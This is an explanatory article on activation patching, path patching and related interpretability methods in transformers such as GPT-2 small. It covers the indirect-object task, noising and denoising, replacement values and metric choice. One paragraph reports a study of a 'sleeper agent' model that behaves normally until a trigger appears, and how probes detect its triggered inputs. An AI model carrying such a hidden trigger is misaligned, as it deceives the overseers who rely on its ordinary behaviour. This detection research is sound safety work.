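# Activation Patching and Path Patching: How They Work and Why They Are Costly at Scale

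## Background: transformer components and the search for those that matter

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the output of a single part with the value that the same part computed on a different input, and measures how much the network's answer changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis among the technique's other names. Path patching applies the same replacement to a connection between two parts. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain the behaviour of trained networks by examining their internal computations. Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current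 language models.

### A transformer as a graph of components

A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum (one for each token position) to which all later parts of the model add. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these parts as reading from and writing to the stream. Each part takes the stream's current value as input, computes a new vector from it and adds that vector back. Parts never overwrite the stream, so a later part can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

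The parts are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head carries information from one position to another. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted average of the stream's vectors, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the values of its neurons, and multiplies those values by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream.

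A standard layer has several heads working in parallel, followed by one MLP layer. If r is the stream that enters the layer, a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of its n heads, and m is the output of its MLP layer, then

r′ = r + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

r″ = r′ + m

Every head computes its output from r, the MLP layer computes its output from r′, and r″ goes on to the next layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on patching, has 12 such layers with 12 heads in each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

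After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and only the differences between logits matter. Because the final stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum, with one term for the starting vector, one for each head and one for each MLP layer.

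Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each component reads it and again before the unembedding. The size of the rescaling depends on everything in the stream at that point, so the components' contributions are not strictly separate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows most of the field in treating the scale as a constant for a given input, an approximation that keeps the contributions additive.

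The same survey represents the computation as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way connections without loops. The nodes are the parts of the model, and the edges are the routes by which the output of one part becomes input to another. The residual stream makes this graph dense. A head in the tenth layer reads a sum that contains the output of every head and MLP in the previous nine layers, so it has a direct edge from each of them, as well as many indirect connections through other nodes. A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output.

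Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. A node can be a whole MLP layer, an attention head, a neuron or a learned feature (a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some recognisable concept), and it can cover all token positions or only one. "Component" here means any of these whose output a researcher can replace.

A forward pass runs the model once from tokens to logits, and the values that the components compute along the way are their activations. Interpretability software lets a researcher save these activations, or overwrite one mid-run and let the rest of the computation proceed from the altered value. A backward pass starts from a single number computed from the output and applies the chain rule backward through the layers to obtain the derivative of that number with respect to every activation in the model. Developers use backward passes in training to decide how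 to adjust the weights. Interpretability researchers leave the weights unchanged and use the derivatives to measure how sensitive the number is to a very small change in each activation.

### Reading activations and replacing them

Zhang and Nanda call localisation a basic goal of mechanistic interpretability. Localisation means identifying which components produce a given behaviour on given inputs. Early evidence suggested that only a few components might matter. Ferrando and colleagues cite 2019 studies in which removing a significant fraction of a model's attention heads did not necessarily hurt its performance. These findings prompted work on what different components contribute.

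One way to look for the components that matter is to train a probe, a small classifier that is often a logistic regression. It takes the activations at some point in the model and learns to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is positive in tone. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers accumulated many such findings between 2016 and 2019.

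A probe cannot establish that the model uses the information. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from learning the task from its own training examples, so a common check is to train a second probe on randomised labels and compare the two. Even when the information is clearly present, it may be a by-product that no later component uses. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to show that information is present and to suggest hypotheses, but advise against drawing causal conclusions from them. They add that a low score does not show that the information is absent.

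MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) examined a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the input. From a small set of contrasting prompts, which did not need to relate to the hidden behaviour, they computed a direction in the activations that separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99% (100% is perfect separation and 50% is chance). They attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The direction is excellent for detecting triggered inputs, but it provides almost no evidence about which components carry out the hidden behaviour.

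Since the logits are a sum, it is also tempting to read off each component's own term and rank the components by size. That gives the direct contribution correctly, layer normalisation aside, and misses the rest. Take a model with a single head and a single MLP layer. With x for the starting vector, a for the head's output, m( ) for the function that the MLP layer computes and U for the unembedding matrix,

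logits = (x + a + m(x + a)) U

The head's output appears twice here, once on its own and once as input to the MLP layer. The term for the head alone, aU, could be near zero even if the MLP layer's output depends entirely on the head's output. This is common in deep models, because many heads affect the result by changing what later heads attend to.

Replacing an activation tests cause more directly. Trained networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because the same input gives the same activations on every run, up to rounding. A researcher can therefore repeat a run with only one value changed and attribute any difference in the answer to that change. If the answer changes, the component's output mattered on that input. If it doesn't, either the model wasn't using the information there or another component compensated for the change, which happens often enough to be a serious problem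 for the method.

### A running example: Mary, John and the drink

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The opening clause introduces two names, the main clause repeats one as its subject, and the model has to supply the other as the indirect object. A simple algorithm solves the task by collecting the names in the sentence, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it occurs in real language use and still has a simple algorithm. They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects.

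Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one (here, Mary minus John). A positive value means that the model favours Mary. Because of softmax, the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a value of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model preferred the indirect object to the subject in 99.3% of them.

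The average probability of the indirect object was only 49%. These figures are compatible because the remaining probability went mostly to words other than the two names, which the logit difference ignores. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component raising the logits of Mary and John equally does not change the difference, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between two names rather than how it comes to predict a name at all.

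A patching experiment also needs a second input to supply the replacement values. For the sentence about Mary and John, this could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The original is the clean input, the altered version is the corrupted input, and together they form a prompt pair. Zhang and Nanda built their corrupted prompts this way, replacing the second mention of the subject with the indirect object. The grammar, the length and the names in the opening clause stay the same, but the right answer is now John, so the logit difference, still computed as Mary minus John, should fall from positive to negative.

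The two prompts in this pair have 14 tokens each, counting the comma, and differ only at the tenth. Attention heads in GPT-2 read only from the current and earlier positions, so every activation at the first nine positions is identical in the two runs. Replacing any of those activations has no effect, and only replacements at the last five positions can change the output.

Wang and colleagues used a different partner prompt, replacing all the names with three unrelated ones so that no name occurred twice and no single answer was right. Heimersheim and Nanda list several more variants for the same kind of sentence, each changing a different property of the input and so revealing different components.

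Researchers usually run such experiments to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and edges that they claim is responsible for a behaviour. The first test of a proposed circuit is its faithfulness, which is how well the model keeps the behaviour when everything outside the circuit is patched or removed. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, mostly by path patching, and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. They then replaced the output of every other head with its average over the prompts containing three unrelated names. The logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the original performance.

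The researchers left all the MLP layers in place, so the 87% describes a circuit of heads inside an otherwise intact model. A circuit can also score well and still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues dropped two of their seven classes of heads, the smaller circuit came even closer to the full model's logit difference, although their other tests showed more easily that it was incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, which is a stricter requirement than scoring close to the full model.

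Finding the candidate components takes many model runs. An exact test of a component means running the model with that component's output replaced, and components have to be replaced one at a time to learn about each separately. For GPT-2 small, covering the attention heads on a single prompt pair takes 144 patched runs, or 2,016 if each of the 14 token positions is tested separately. Testing edges takes far more runs, because the graph has far more edges than nodes. The total compute is modest for a model of that size, but larger models have more components and need more compute for each run. Ferrando and colleagues judge that running one forward pass for every patched element becomes impractical when the model is large.

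## Activation patching step by step

To patch one component, a researcher needs a prompt pair, a metric and three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda describe the procedure this way:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and read the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the component's output with the value saved in step 1, let the rest of the model continue from there, and read the metric again.

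The component's effect is the difference between the last two readings. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that each position has the same role in both.

In the third run, the software patches a sixth-layer head at the tenth token, the only position where the two prompts about Mary and John differ. The run repeats the second exactly until the model reaches this head. The software then discards the vector the head has just computed and adds the clean one to the residual stream instead, which shifts the stream by the clean output minus the corrupted output. The patch does not affect the other heads in the sixth layer, because they have already read the stream. The layer's MLP reads the altered stream and computes a new output, as does every later component at the tenth position. Attention heads in later layers carry the change to positions eleven to fourteen. The model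 computes all these later values afresh from activations that are corrupted except for one clean contribution, rather than copying them from the saved clean run.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the patched run in a notation from causal inference. The expression do(c ← v) means that the researcher forces the variable c to the value v, whatever its usual causes would have made it. Let L(clean) and L(corrupted) be the metric in the two ordinary runs, and let c(clean) and c(corrupted) be the activations of component c in those runs. The metric in the patched run is then

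L(corrupted | do(c ← c(clean)))

The same notation also covers overwriting a set of components in one run. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, in which researchers replace components one at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory patching, in which they replace many at once to check a circuit they have already proposed.

Exploratory patching usually takes the form of a sweep. In pseudocode, a sweep over every head and position looks like this:

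```
clean_logits, clean_outputs = run(clean_prompt), saving all head outputs
corrupted_logits = run(corrupted_prompt)
gap = metric(clean_logits) - metric(corrupted_logits)

for each layer:
    for each head in the layer:
        for each token position:
            patched_logits = run(corrupted_prompt),
                with the output of this head at this position
                replaced by clean_outputs[layer, head, position]
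            change = metric(patched_logits) - metric(corrupted_logits)
            score[layer, head, position] = change / gap
```

Dividing by the gap puts the scores on a common scale. Researchers usually plot the resulting table of scores as a heat map and look for the few bright cells.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above is denoising, because it puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Noising goes the other way. The researcher saves the activations from the corrupted prompt, runs the model on the clean prompt, and overwrites one component with its corrupted value. With the signs arranged so that a positive effect means that the component supports the behaviour, the two effects are

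noising effect = L(clean) − L(clean | do(c ← c(corrupted)))

denoising effect = L(corrupted | do(c ← c(clean))) − L(corrupted)

Kramár and colleagues use noising but subtract in the opposite order, so a helpful component gets a negative number. They average this number over many prompt pairs and then take the absolute value, to rank components by how much they matter in either direction.

| | Noising | Denoising |
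|---|---|---|
| The patched run uses | the clean prompt | the corrupted prompt |
| The replacement value comes from | the corrupted run | the clean run |
| A large positive effect means that the activation is | necessary to maintain the behaviour | sufficient to restore the behaviour |
| Other names | resample ablation | causal tracing, knock-in |

"Sufficient" and "necessary" are Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, and both are relative to the rest of the run. An activation that restores the behaviour also relies on everything the two prompts share, including the sentence's grammar and most of its words.

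"Activation patching" and "interchange intervention" both cover either direction. "Causal mediation analysis" refers to the wider framework, though many papers also use it for the operation itself. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for denoising in general and others only for a version that corrupts the prompt with random noise. Papers also differ in their names for the two runs. The run that supplies the activation is the source, and the run that receives it is the destination or base.

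An effect in raw logits is hard to compare across prompts, so Zhang and Nanda divide it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The normalised scores are

noising score = noising effect / (L(clean) − L(corrupted))

denoising score = denoising effect / (L(clean) − L(corrupted))

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, a gap of 4. A researcher denoises one head, and the logit difference in the corrupted run rises from −1 to 1. The effect is 2 and the score is 2/4 = 0.5, so the patch has recovered half of the gap. The researcher then noises the same head, and the logit difference in the clean run falls from 3 to 2.5. The effect is 0.5 and the score is 0.5/4 = 0.125, so the patch has lost an eighth of the gap. The two scores can differ this much because a head's effect depends on the state of the components around it.

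Scores usually lie between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't restrict them to that range. If denoising another head in this example lowered the logit difference from −1 to −1.4, that head would score −0.1, meaning its clean output pushes the model away from the right answer. A score can also exceed 1 if a patch pushes the metric past its clean value. If the clean and corrupted runs nearly agree on a prompt pair, the gap is close to zero and the ratio for that pair can be enormous. When averaging over many prompts, it is therefore safer to divide the average effect by the average gap than to average the ratios.

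### Origins in causal mediation analysis

The patched run comes from a problem in causal inference, which is how to separate the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. A drug might act on an illness directly but also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them might affect the illness too. The aspirin is then a mediator. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines the natural indirect effect, which isolates the route through the mediator. The treatment stays at its reference value while the mediator takes the value it would have had under the treatment, and the indirect effect is the resulting change in the outcome. For the drug, this means comparing untreated patients who take their usual amount of aspirin with untreated patients who take as much as the drug would have led them to take.

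Researchers can't observe that second group directly in a trial, because they can't see the same patient both with and without the drug. The equivalent experiment is easy in a neural network. The treatment is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the mediator is a component, and the indirect effect is exactly the denoising effect.

Pearl's natural direct effect keeps the mediator at its reference value and changes the treatment. In patching, this corresponds to the noised run, which uses the clean prompt with the component set to its corrupted value. In the invented example, the direct effect of going from corrupted to clean is 2.5 − (−1) = 3.5 and the indirect effect is 1 − (−1) = 2. They add up to 5.5, but the total effect is 4. By Pearl's theorem, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The reverse change goes from the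 clean prompt to the corrupted one with the head held at its clean value, so its direct effect is 1 − 3 = −2, and the total is 2 − (−2) = 4. Direct and indirect effects in the same direction add up to the total only when the noising and denoising effects are equal.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to gender bias in GPT-2 and several other language models. In their worked example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rises to about 13.1. To find the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes for "man", and measured the proportional change in the ratio. The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates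 and 169 professions.

For attention heads, they used longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and they replaced the heads' attention weights. Most patching work since then has replaced heads' outputs instead. Patching the weights changes which positions a head reads from, but the information it reads there still comes from the current run.

The effects were concentrated in a few heads. In GPT-2 small, patching a well-chosen set of 10 heads had as much effect as patching all 144 together, and the first six heads chosen came from two neighbouring layers in the middle of the model. A model with random weights showed no similar pattern. The figure of 10 slightly overstates the concentration, because many of the other heads reduced the effect. A set of helpful heads could therefore match the total without including every head that contributed to it.

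Vig and colleagues also checked whether the heads acted separately, and the sum of the individual effects came within 11.3% of the joint effect in every comparison. The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they call surprising for a nonlinear model. Noising and denoising should therefore roughly agree for gender bias in these models, but the identity above gives no reason to expect the same for other behaviours.

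### Interchange interventions

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the same operation to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, rather than to measure how much a component matters. They call the operation an interchange intervention, a term from earlier work by Geiger and two other colleagues.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it computes x + y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and replaces the activation at that location with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 while z is still 3, so the output should be 12. The researcher repeats the test for every pair of inputs. If the output always matches the algorithm's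 prediction, the location plays the causal role of x + y.

An interchange intervention is a stricter test than a patching score because it compares the output with one specific predicted answer, while a patching score measures how far the output moved. The researcher needs a candidate algorithm before starting, and has to search for the places in the network where the algorithm's intermediate results might be.

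Geiger and colleagues then applied the test to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used artificial sentences full of quantifiers and negations, which they could label with a known tree-shaped algorithm. A model based on BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, got 88% of the hardest test set right, and an older type of network got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed the structure of the algorithm and that the weaker network did not. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later and more general account of the theory, measures the closeness of the match by the accuracy of the predictions under such interventions.

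### What a high score shows

If a head gets a high denoising score, the researcher can conclude that its clean output carries information about the difference between the two prompts, and that later components use that information in a way that changes the metric. This conclusion applies only to the prompts in the experiment and the property that differs between them. The same head could score zero on another pair of prompts.

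A high score shows that information passes through a location, but not where it came from. The prompts about Mary and John differ only at the tenth position. Replacing the starting vector there makes the model process the clean prompt, so the score is exactly 1. If we instead replace the whole residual stream at the last position after the final layer, the score is also exactly 1, because the logits for the next word depend on nothing else. But this second patch includes the results of all earlier computation. A head in the middle of the model can likewise score highly just because it collects what earlier components computed.

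For this reason, a single high score is less useful than a series of them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to heads and neurons. In the example above, the high scores move from the tenth position to the last across the layers. The layers where this shift happens are a good place to look for the heads that carried the information.

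The score also doesn't show what the component computes. A head that copies a name from one position to another and a head that works out which name to copy could have identical scores. Even an interchange intervention doesn't fully answer this question. In the addition example, a network might keep x and y side by side at the location and add them only later. After the swap it would hold 4 and 5 there and still output 12, so it would pass every test that a network with x + y at that location would pass. The test shows that the location determines the contribution of x and y to the answer, but not that the addition has already taken place. A researcher has to look at the activation itself or at the weights that read it to find out whether it has.

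Low scores can also mislead. Zhang and Nanda ran a denoising sweep over the heads of GPT-2 small on 500 Mary-and-John-style prompts and flagged every head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. With the logit difference as the metric, all the heads they flagged belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. But they flagged only one of the circuit's three name mover heads, which copy the right name into the output and are among the heads that act most directly on the answer.

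### Weight Patching: looking for the source in the parameters

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the components that pass information on from those whose own parameters produce it. Their method replaces weights instead of activations and keeps the prompt the same. It needs two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model, run it, and measure how much closer it comes to the trained version. If the copied weights recover part of the trained version's ability, they are a candidate source of that ability.

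Whether a model is following an instruction is hard to read from the next token, so Sun and colleagues used an internal metric. They ran the trained version on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. The metric F is the similarity between a model's residual stream at that point and this average direction. The score for a component is the average over prompts of

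(F(base model with the component's trained weights) − F(base model)) / (F(trained model) − F(base model))

This has the same form as a normalised denoising score, with the base model in place of the corrupted run. For comparison, they also patched activations, inserting one component's activation from the trained version into a run of the base model on the same prompt.

On a task that requires answers in capital letters, with the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2, activation patching ranked attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them highest. Weight patching ranked neurons in the early layers highest, and the two rankings had little overlap. When Sun and colleagues disabled a few of the top heads from activation patching, the damage was severe, but restoring only those heads to the base model brought back little of the ability. Disabling the early neurons from weight patching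 did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more of the ability.

They propose that the early neurons produce a signal, which the middle heads gather and route onward. To check this, they traced backwards from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supplied them. For the capital-letters task, weight patching had also found an average of 51% of the traced neurons. Across all six tasks, the average was 35%, so the two groups are related but far from identical.

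Part of the contrast between heads and neurons may come from the method. Sun and colleagues transplanted all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because in many models several heads share key and value weights. A head whose training had mostly changed its key and value weights would therefore score lower than it should. They also chose the six tasks because the internal direction was reliable there, and excluded the benchmark's other tasks because it was too weak.

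The method also can only find changes made by the extra training, because it compares the models before and after that training. If the base model already has an ability, copying weights between the two versions will not reveal it. For the behaviours in most patching research, such as choosing between Mary and John in GPT-2 small, there is no further-trained version to copy weights from.

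## Choosing the corrupted input and the metric

Patching can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. The scores then show more or less of that, depending on the metric.

### Three partners for one prompt

A researcher could pair "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with any of these:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the name that occurs twice.
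- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which removes the repetition and both original names.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which changes only the order of the opening names.

In the first pair, both prompts contain a repeated name. A head that signals only that some name has occurred before would give the same output on both, so its score would be zero. The second pair can give that head a nonzero score, but it also gives nonzero scores to heads that carry the names themselves, and the scores don't distinguish the two groups.

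Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used the third kind of pair to isolate position. Four "S-inhibition" heads in GPT-2 small send the name movers a signal that steers them away from the repeated name, largely by indicating whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. Patching only this signal from the reversed prompt shifts the model away from Mary and towards John, although Mary is the right answer to both prompts. The two unpatched runs have nearly the same logit difference, so Makelov and colleagues divided the effect by the clean logit difference rather than by the gap between the runs.

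The choice of which token to corrupt also matters. In the sweep where Zhang and Nanda missed two of the three name movers, they had changed the second mention of the subject. When they changed the two opening names instead, they found all three with almost every combination of corruption and metric. They suggest that changing the second mention traces where the model handles the indirect object or its position, while changing the opening names traces where it handles the names' values. They recommend corrupting different tokens in turn.

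The choice of corrupted input also affects what the score means. With the first pair, the corrupted logit difference is roughly the negative of the clean one. A patch that only removes the model's preference for the corrupted answer, leaving both names equally likely, brings the difference to zero and scores 0.5. With three unrelated names, the difference starts near zero, so the same effect scores close to 0.

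### What to put in a component's place

The replacement value can also come from a source other than a matched prompt. Researchers have used several replacement values for ablation, which means replacing a component's output to simulate its absence.

| Replacement | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a matched prompt | The prompts differ only in the property under study | For some behaviours no good match exists |
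| Activation from a random prompt in the dataset | A randomly chosen value is uninformative | It brings in details of the other prompt |
| Activation after adding noise to the word embeddings | Noise erases the key words and leaves the model otherwise working | Later layers receive inputs unlike any in training |
| Zero | Zero means "no contribution" | Later components may rely on a constant part of the output |
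| Dataset mean | The average is neutral | The average may be a value that the component never takes |
| Learned constant (optimal ablation) | The least harmful constant isolates the loss of information | It needs training, and the constant may itself be an unusual value |

The mean can be a problem because it may be a value that later components have never received from that component. For example, a component that always outputs either 1 or −1 could have a mean of 0.

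Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt the model. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need. Spoofing adds false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or produce a combination of signals that it never met in training. Only deletion measures the component's importance, and Li and Janson try to keep spoofing to a minimum by replacing the component's output with the constant

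a* = the value of a that minimises the average over prompts x of D(M(x | do(c ← a)), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's ordinary output, and D measures how far the patched output is from it. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because each one is either a constant, such as zero or the mean, or a random draw from constants, and no constant does less average damage than a*.

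Li and Janson compared four replacement values for the outputs of heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as the activation from a random prompt, and 33.0% as much as the mean. All four replacements remove everything the component's output conveys about the particular prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing, in which the replacement value itself does harm. If they are right, spoofing caused most of the damage that the older ablations measured.

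The optimal constant also ranked components most like matched prompts did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. This is useful support, although a constant removes all the prompt-specific information in a component, while a matched prompt removes only the part that differs between the prompts. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value may convey something to later components. The choice of replacement value also affects a circuit's score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.

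### Causal tracing of factual recall

In the best-known experiment with noise, Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model retrieves a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Their procedure, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, is a form of denoising called causal tracing. They corrupted the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" by adding Gaussian noise to the subject's token embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, which lowered the probability of "Paris". They then restored the clean activations at one position in a window of adjacent layers and measured how much of the probability returned.

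Restoring MLP layers had its largest effect in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers recall the fact. To confirm this, they rewrote facts by editing the weights of a single MLP layer in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The edits worked best when they targeted the last subject token and generalised best in the middle layers. But later work, which Makelov and colleagues discuss, found that such edits also succeed in layers where the fact does not appear to be stored, so a successful edit is weak evidence of a fact's location.

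Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of matched prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

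The difference does not prove that noise exaggerates how concentrated the effects are, because token replacement gave the more concentrated result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. But Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism itself. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the repeated name reversed the roles of the two names but kept this pattern intact. Adding noise to it left the weights on the two names at 0.26 and 0.21, with neither clearly preferred. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered the whole logit difference under token replacement (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Under noise, an early head that normally helps with the task also appeared to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend token replacement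 wherever a suitable partner exists.

Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a learned constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise made the differences between layers smaller, the opposite of what Zhang and Nanda had found for MLP layers at the subject. Because noise can change these differences in either direction, a researcher can't correct for it afterwards.

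### Probability, logit difference and layer windows

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested whether the importance of the last subject token depended on that choice. They added up the effects of the MLP windows over all layers at that token and divided by the sum for the middle tokens of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
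|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the metric, the last subject token had less total effect than the middle subject tokens. The claim that the model recalls facts at the last subject token therefore depends partly on the metric.

Using probability as the metric can also make it harder to detect components that lower the score of the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads, called "negative name movers", which lower the score of the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's runs with the repeated name replaced, the average probability of the original indirect object was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by more than 0.027 to count as detected. One of the two lowered it by 0.022, so it was detected with logit difference but not with probability.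 In the runs with three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and neither head was detected with it.

Logits have no such floor, which is one reason why Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference. It does require a specific wrong answer, which noise doesn't supply. For their comparison, they borrowed the answer to the matched prompt. They also consider the KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits. This metric compares the whole output distribution with the clean one, and the effect of a patch is

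D(clean ‖ corrupted) − D(clean ‖ patched)

It includes every change in the output, whether or not the change concerns the choice between the two answers.

Patching several layers together makes the result harder to interpret. In GPT-2 XL, jointly patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums of the single-layer effects, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study. The layers may perform a step together that none can perform alone, or the joint patch may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In both cases, the score measures the effect of the whole window rather than of any one layer. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first, and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

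### Activations that no input produces

Matched prompts reduce the problem of unnatural activations without removing it. The replacement value comes from a real run, but the activations around it come from a different prompt, and there may be no single input that produces that combination.

The danger is easiest to see when researchers patch one direction inside a component rather than its whole output. Let a be the activation in the source run, b the activation in the run that receives the patch, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

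b + ((a − b) · v) v

which changes the amount of v in b and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by gradient descent, choosing the direction whose patch best produces the desired change in the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can select a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

In their toy network, an input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third, so the network returns x. For inputs 1 and 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third value from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which matches the second run. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. But the first hidden value has no connection to the output, and the second is zero on every real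 input. The patch changes the output only because it uses the difference in the first value to activate the second.

They found the same pattern in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations cannot affect its output. Patching along a direction found by DAS reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% after they removed the part of this direction that could not affect the output. Patching the whole layer increased the logit difference by 8%. Patching along a direction that DAS found in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

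Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that a genuine representation will usually vary partly in dimensions that later weights ignore, so the test can reject good explanations. Their example is the toy network's third hidden value, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Removing the part of this direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

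That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, because only one direction in the toy network's hidden layer affects the output. The network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the labels are artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions.

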